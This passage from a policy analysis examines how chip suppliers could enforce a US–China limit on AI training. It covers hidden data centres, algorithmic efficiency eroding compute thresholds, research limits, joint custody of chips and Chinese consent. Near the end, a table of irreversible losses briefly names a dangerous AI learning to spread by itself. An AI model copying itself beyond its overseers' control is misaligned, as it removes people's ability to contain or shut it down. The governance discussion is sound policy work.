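A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which stand out in satellite images beside a fairly small building. One program for spotting data centres from above found every site over 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container.

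Electricity records have the same weakness. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the demand of about 100 H100s, was 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these data centres.

Those findings assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. A government could put them inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a great deal of power, so Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore depend heavily on informers. A site with thousands of chips needs technicians, electricians and researchers, any of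 whom might report it.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it rests on a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, what would happen after a violation, or any legal or commercial obstacles. They are more confident about tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones, but here they largely assume that the measures in Scher and colleagues' treaty would work, so their paper is not an independent test of those measures.

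A comparison of eight proposals found that they paid most attention to monitoring declared chips. Six would track chip production, but only three would inspect chip factories and only two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. This emphasis seems wrong if suppliers are to do much of the enforcing. Good tracking from the start would narrow the search for hidden chips, since the hidden stock could then grow only through theft or false reporting.

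Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler way to keep that stock from growing: stop making AI chips. Each government could use satellite images and electricity data to confirm that the other's factories had closed, without tracking individual chips. They think a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough, but they were writing in 2025 and assumed that the world might not yet have built the chips dangerous AI would need. A halt would not remove the 20.2 million chips already in use, though that number would fall as they wore out. It would also cost suppliers far more than tracking would, because they would lose their most profitable business.

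## What would weaken an agreement enforced through suppliers

All of these proposals rely on frontier AI needing large numbers of chips from a few suppliers, but developers need less computing each year to build a model of a given ability. The governments with legal power over the suppliers also host the leading AI developers. The stricter designs also need China's consent, and China has mostly encountered these suppliers as tools of American policy.

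### The falling cost of a given capability

Researchers usually call the saving in computing algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmark tests to score 179 models on one scale of capability. Multiplying a model's training compute by 2.7 raised its score by 0.168 points. Better methods and data raised the leading models' scores by another 0.297 points a year without extra compute. A year of these improvements therefore had the same effect as increasing compute about sixfold (0.297 ÷ 0.168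 ≈ 1.8, and 2.7^1.8 ≈ 6).

The 0.168 figure is an average from three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately imply savings of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. The full range is from no saving to fiftyfold.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low figure comes from a study of models released up to 2023. The high one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a colleague of Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That study tracked the least computing anyone had needed to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. This is the right quantity for judging whether a cheat could copy an existing model, but the figure of 60 depends on subjective weights, and the median capability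 level gives 16. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The effect on a compute threshold follows from a short formula:

compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ (yearly saving)^(number of years)

For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the estimates give:

| Yearly saving | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Source |
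|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years | Ho and colleagues |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years | MIRI |

If the computing needed to train the model fell sixfold a year, after three years it would be less than half of the 10^24-operation limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A developer could then train the model lawfully with the inspectors' approval. A cheat might be able to train it without approval, because the treaty lets anyone run 16 H100s undeclared, and on the treaty's faster assumptions those chips could do that much computing in about 11 months. However, they have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which would make it hard to train a very large model.

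Some frontier models already take less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December that the company had used less than that for most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A model that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would need less than 10^24 in about two years.

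In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, and guessed that one of the strongest had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If the most dangerous abilities appear only at that level, a 10^24 limit would hold for about seven months longer.

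The table may also overstate how quickly small training runs catch up. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some innovations don't help small runs or make them worse. A developer limited to small runs would miss much of the gain from such innovations.

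Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's output, particularly helps small training runs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train. An agreement that let companies keep running today's large models would also let cheats use them for distillation.

### Lower thresholds and limits on research

Governments could lower the compute threshold as training methods improve. Anthropic wants something similar in domestic regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it backed SB 53, a California AI law, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. If methods improve sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

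An international agreement would also have to lower its size limit for exempt clusters over time. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than three after one year and to less than half of one after two. The rules would then apply to single chips, and eventually to ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor even if monitoring them were possible. TSMC and Nvidia could still count the chips they sold, but inspectors could not visit all the buyers.

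Lowering the threshold would also take repeated political decisions. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change it immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China must both approve, so a government whose companies stood to lose most could block the change.

Another option is to limit how good a model is instead of how much computing it took. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls whether a model improves through better methods or more chips. Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.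 Suppliers also could not enforce such a limit, because TSMC's records don't show how well a customer's model predicts text.

The more direct response is to restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more capable general-purpose AI and let developers use only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Monitoring may be feasible, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But a single advance developed in secret could matter a great deal. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the older rate of threefold a year.

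Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Governments would have to decide which computer science people may study, and would stop some useful work along with the dangerous work. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and a government might not open its classified programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research, watching human researchers will achieve much less.

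Suppliers could help here by limiting the chips available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth would slow progress to about 35% of its former rate, stretching the 2.6 years in the table to more than seven. But if AI gave a laboratory 6.6 times as much research labour, the slowdown would disappear. The model's exponents are also assumptions and could be wrong. Even so, a limit on research compute looks easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, as long as inspectors can find the chips.

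### Who could bind the suppliers' own governments

The American government could stop an American company from training a model by passing a law, without help from ASML or TSMC. If it did not want to, the suppliers would be in a poor position to force it to act, because Nvidia and the main design-software companies operate under American law, and most of the other suppliers are in countries that rely on the United States for protection, parts or both.

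The allied supplier states could decide on their own to stop supplying the United States. The Netherlands could in principle deny licences for ASML machines bound for American factories, while Taiwan and South Korea could withhold processors and memory. The research group Forethought suggests that such countries use their position to secure access to American AI, if necessary by threatening to sell chips and equipment to China instead, though it concedes that this threat is far outside what politicians would consider today. It also suggests that they demand kill switches on American data centres in case Washington breaks the deal.

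That threat would also be wrong for a safety agreement, because it would speed up China's AI companies. To enforce a limit, the supplier states would have to refuse to supply both countries at once, losing their most important customers while facing retaliation from two superpowers. They would be unlikely to do so unless one of the superpowers supported them.

Researchers have proposed several ways to share control so that enforcement does not depend on Washington alone.

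**Joint custody** would require keys from more than one government to operate chips or shut them down. Belfield lists such multiparty control among the features that chipmakers could add. If chips stopped unless both Washington and Beijing renewed their licences, either could halt a violation, but could also switch off the other's lawful AI services during a trade dispute. If chips kept running until both agreed to stop them, the United States could protect its own companies by withholding its key. A third keyholder could break the tie, but neither superpower would readily give another country the deciding vote. A government could also try to remove the locks from chips on its territory.

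An **international inspectorate** modelled on the IAEA could expose a violation but would depend on governments to respond. It might also take too long to set up. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that seven years passed between the first American proposal for international nuclear control in 1946 and the speech that started serious talks. Governments needed three more years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another to bring it into force, making 11 years in total. AI training could become more than 200 times cheaper in just three years if its cost fell sixfold a year. Countries with young AI industries, such as France and the United Arab Emirates, may also resist an American-led scheme. France's AI commission complained that President Biden's AI order would reinforce American dominance.

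Scher and colleagues' draft relies on mutual vetoes. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would have to agree on every new policy, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Neither could loosen the limits alone or use the inspectors against the other. But the council must also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. As written, that article appears to let a government veto a visit to its own secret data centre. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have no vote at first, although their companies would do much of the work.

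An inspectorate with permanent posts in factories and data centres looks the most useful of the three, because it would not need a suspect's permission for each visit. Inspectors would probably notice if TSMC began sending chips to an undeclared site, and the other side could then respond before a large training run finished. The United States could expel the inspectors, but that would also warn the other side.

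Enforcement through suppliers requires the American government to want a limit. Barnett argues that leaders who feared AI enough to restrain their own companies would probably fear it enough to enforce the rules on others. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are a good counterexample to the claim that great powers never accept inspections, but they are less reassuring about what happens when a government changes its mind, since Washington can reverse a chip policy within months.

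### Chinese consent

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials had an obvious reason to be suspicious, because the essay proposed both slowing everyone down and keeping China behind.

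Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently. He argues that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. On this view, chip controls are useful because they give China a reason to negotiate, and because the United States can offer to lift them as well as to restrain itself.

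A mutual limit would give China something it can't buy, an end to American companies' progress at the frontier, but it would not make the two countries equal. At the end of 2025, Google alone had about twice as much AI computing power as all of China, even counting smuggled chips. If a treaty banned large training runs but let everyone run existing models, American companies could still serve far more users. China would probably ask for more chips under inspection, or for a cap on the American stock of chips. Washington would find either demand hard to accept after years of trying to widen the gap.

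Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, for three reasons. Smugglers can evade the controls, and better algorithms let developers use fewer chips. Countries also increasingly compete over how widely they use AI, which does not always require the largest models.

These are stronger arguments against using controls to preserve an American lead than against a mutual agreement. Smuggling would be easier to stop if Chinese police helped. The spread of small, useful models matters much more for economic competition than for a limit on the largest training runs. Only the point about algorithms applies equally to both. Chatham House itself recommends compute thresholds, along with limits on how people use models and checks on who rents them. Governments would need to know where the chips were to enforce those thresholds.

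Its criticism of American inconsistency is more damaging to Salib's plan. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted access to American chips, but President Trump scrapped it in May 2025. He later let Nvidia sell the H200 to China while Congress worked on tighter rules. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that promised chips would keep arriving. Beijing has itself limited H200 imports, which suggests that it already values independence over a supply that the next president could cut off.

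Relief from export controls should be worth something to Beijing for the next few years because Chinese companies still want foreign chips and memory. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to pay for substitutes, including its own EUV machine, and to stay ready to retaliate with its rare earths. Relief will probably be worth less as those substitutes improve.

Chinese progress could make a reciprocal agreement easier. If China had its own advanced factories, it would enter the talks as a supplier, as the Soviet Union did in the nuclear talks of 1975. It could open its factories in exchange for access to American ones, instead of accepting a system that depended entirely on foreign companies. Barnett thinks a deal between the United States and China is plausible now because they lead in AI and can each bring their allies along. He warns that a deal would become harder if more countries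 developed frontier AI, and that a war between the two would rule it out.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how hard they would be to undo:

| How hard to reverse | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | states refuse inspections; cheats defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain too much influence; threats of punishment lose credibility |
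| Difficult | governments lose track of existing chips or new production; developers learn to train across many small clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes prevent a deal |
| Almost impossible | training methods become more efficient; a new kind of AI needs far less computing; someone trains or releases a dangerous model; a dangerous AI learns to spread by itself |

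The political obstacles are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. A future Chinese or American leader could admit inspectors whom a predecessor had refused, but nobody could withdraw a training method after thousands of people had learned it.

A dangerous model would be especially hard to contain once trained. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. The leading open models fit into about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Suppliers could limit how many copies ran at once, but could do little to stop someone from running one.

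Barnett therefore wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, and so easy to inspect, while they decide whether they need an agreement. He would let chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept verification later. He would also encourage small buyers to rent computing from large data centres instead of owning chips. These measures would cause fairly little disruption, since AI development could continue in the meantime.

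Chatham House recommends almost the opposite, with like-minded states spreading digital infrastructure among themselves so that no single government controls every layer. A country that rents all its computing from American companies is easy to monitor but also easy to cut off, so it has good reason to want its own data centres. Governments could partly reconcile the two aims by building more data centres in more countries and registering the chips in all of them. That would cost more than Barnett's plan and need more inspectors.

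Strict limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China keep chip production concentrated outside China for now, but they also encourage it to build a second supply chain that foreign inspectors cannot enter. A second chain would do little harm to an agreement if it had only a few large factories and China let inspectors into them. Barnett's condition for exporting equipment would allow sales to China if China credibly accepted verification. Washington has not offered that deal, and the MATCH Act would make it harder to offer because the bill asks allies to withhold the machines whether or not China would accept inspectors.
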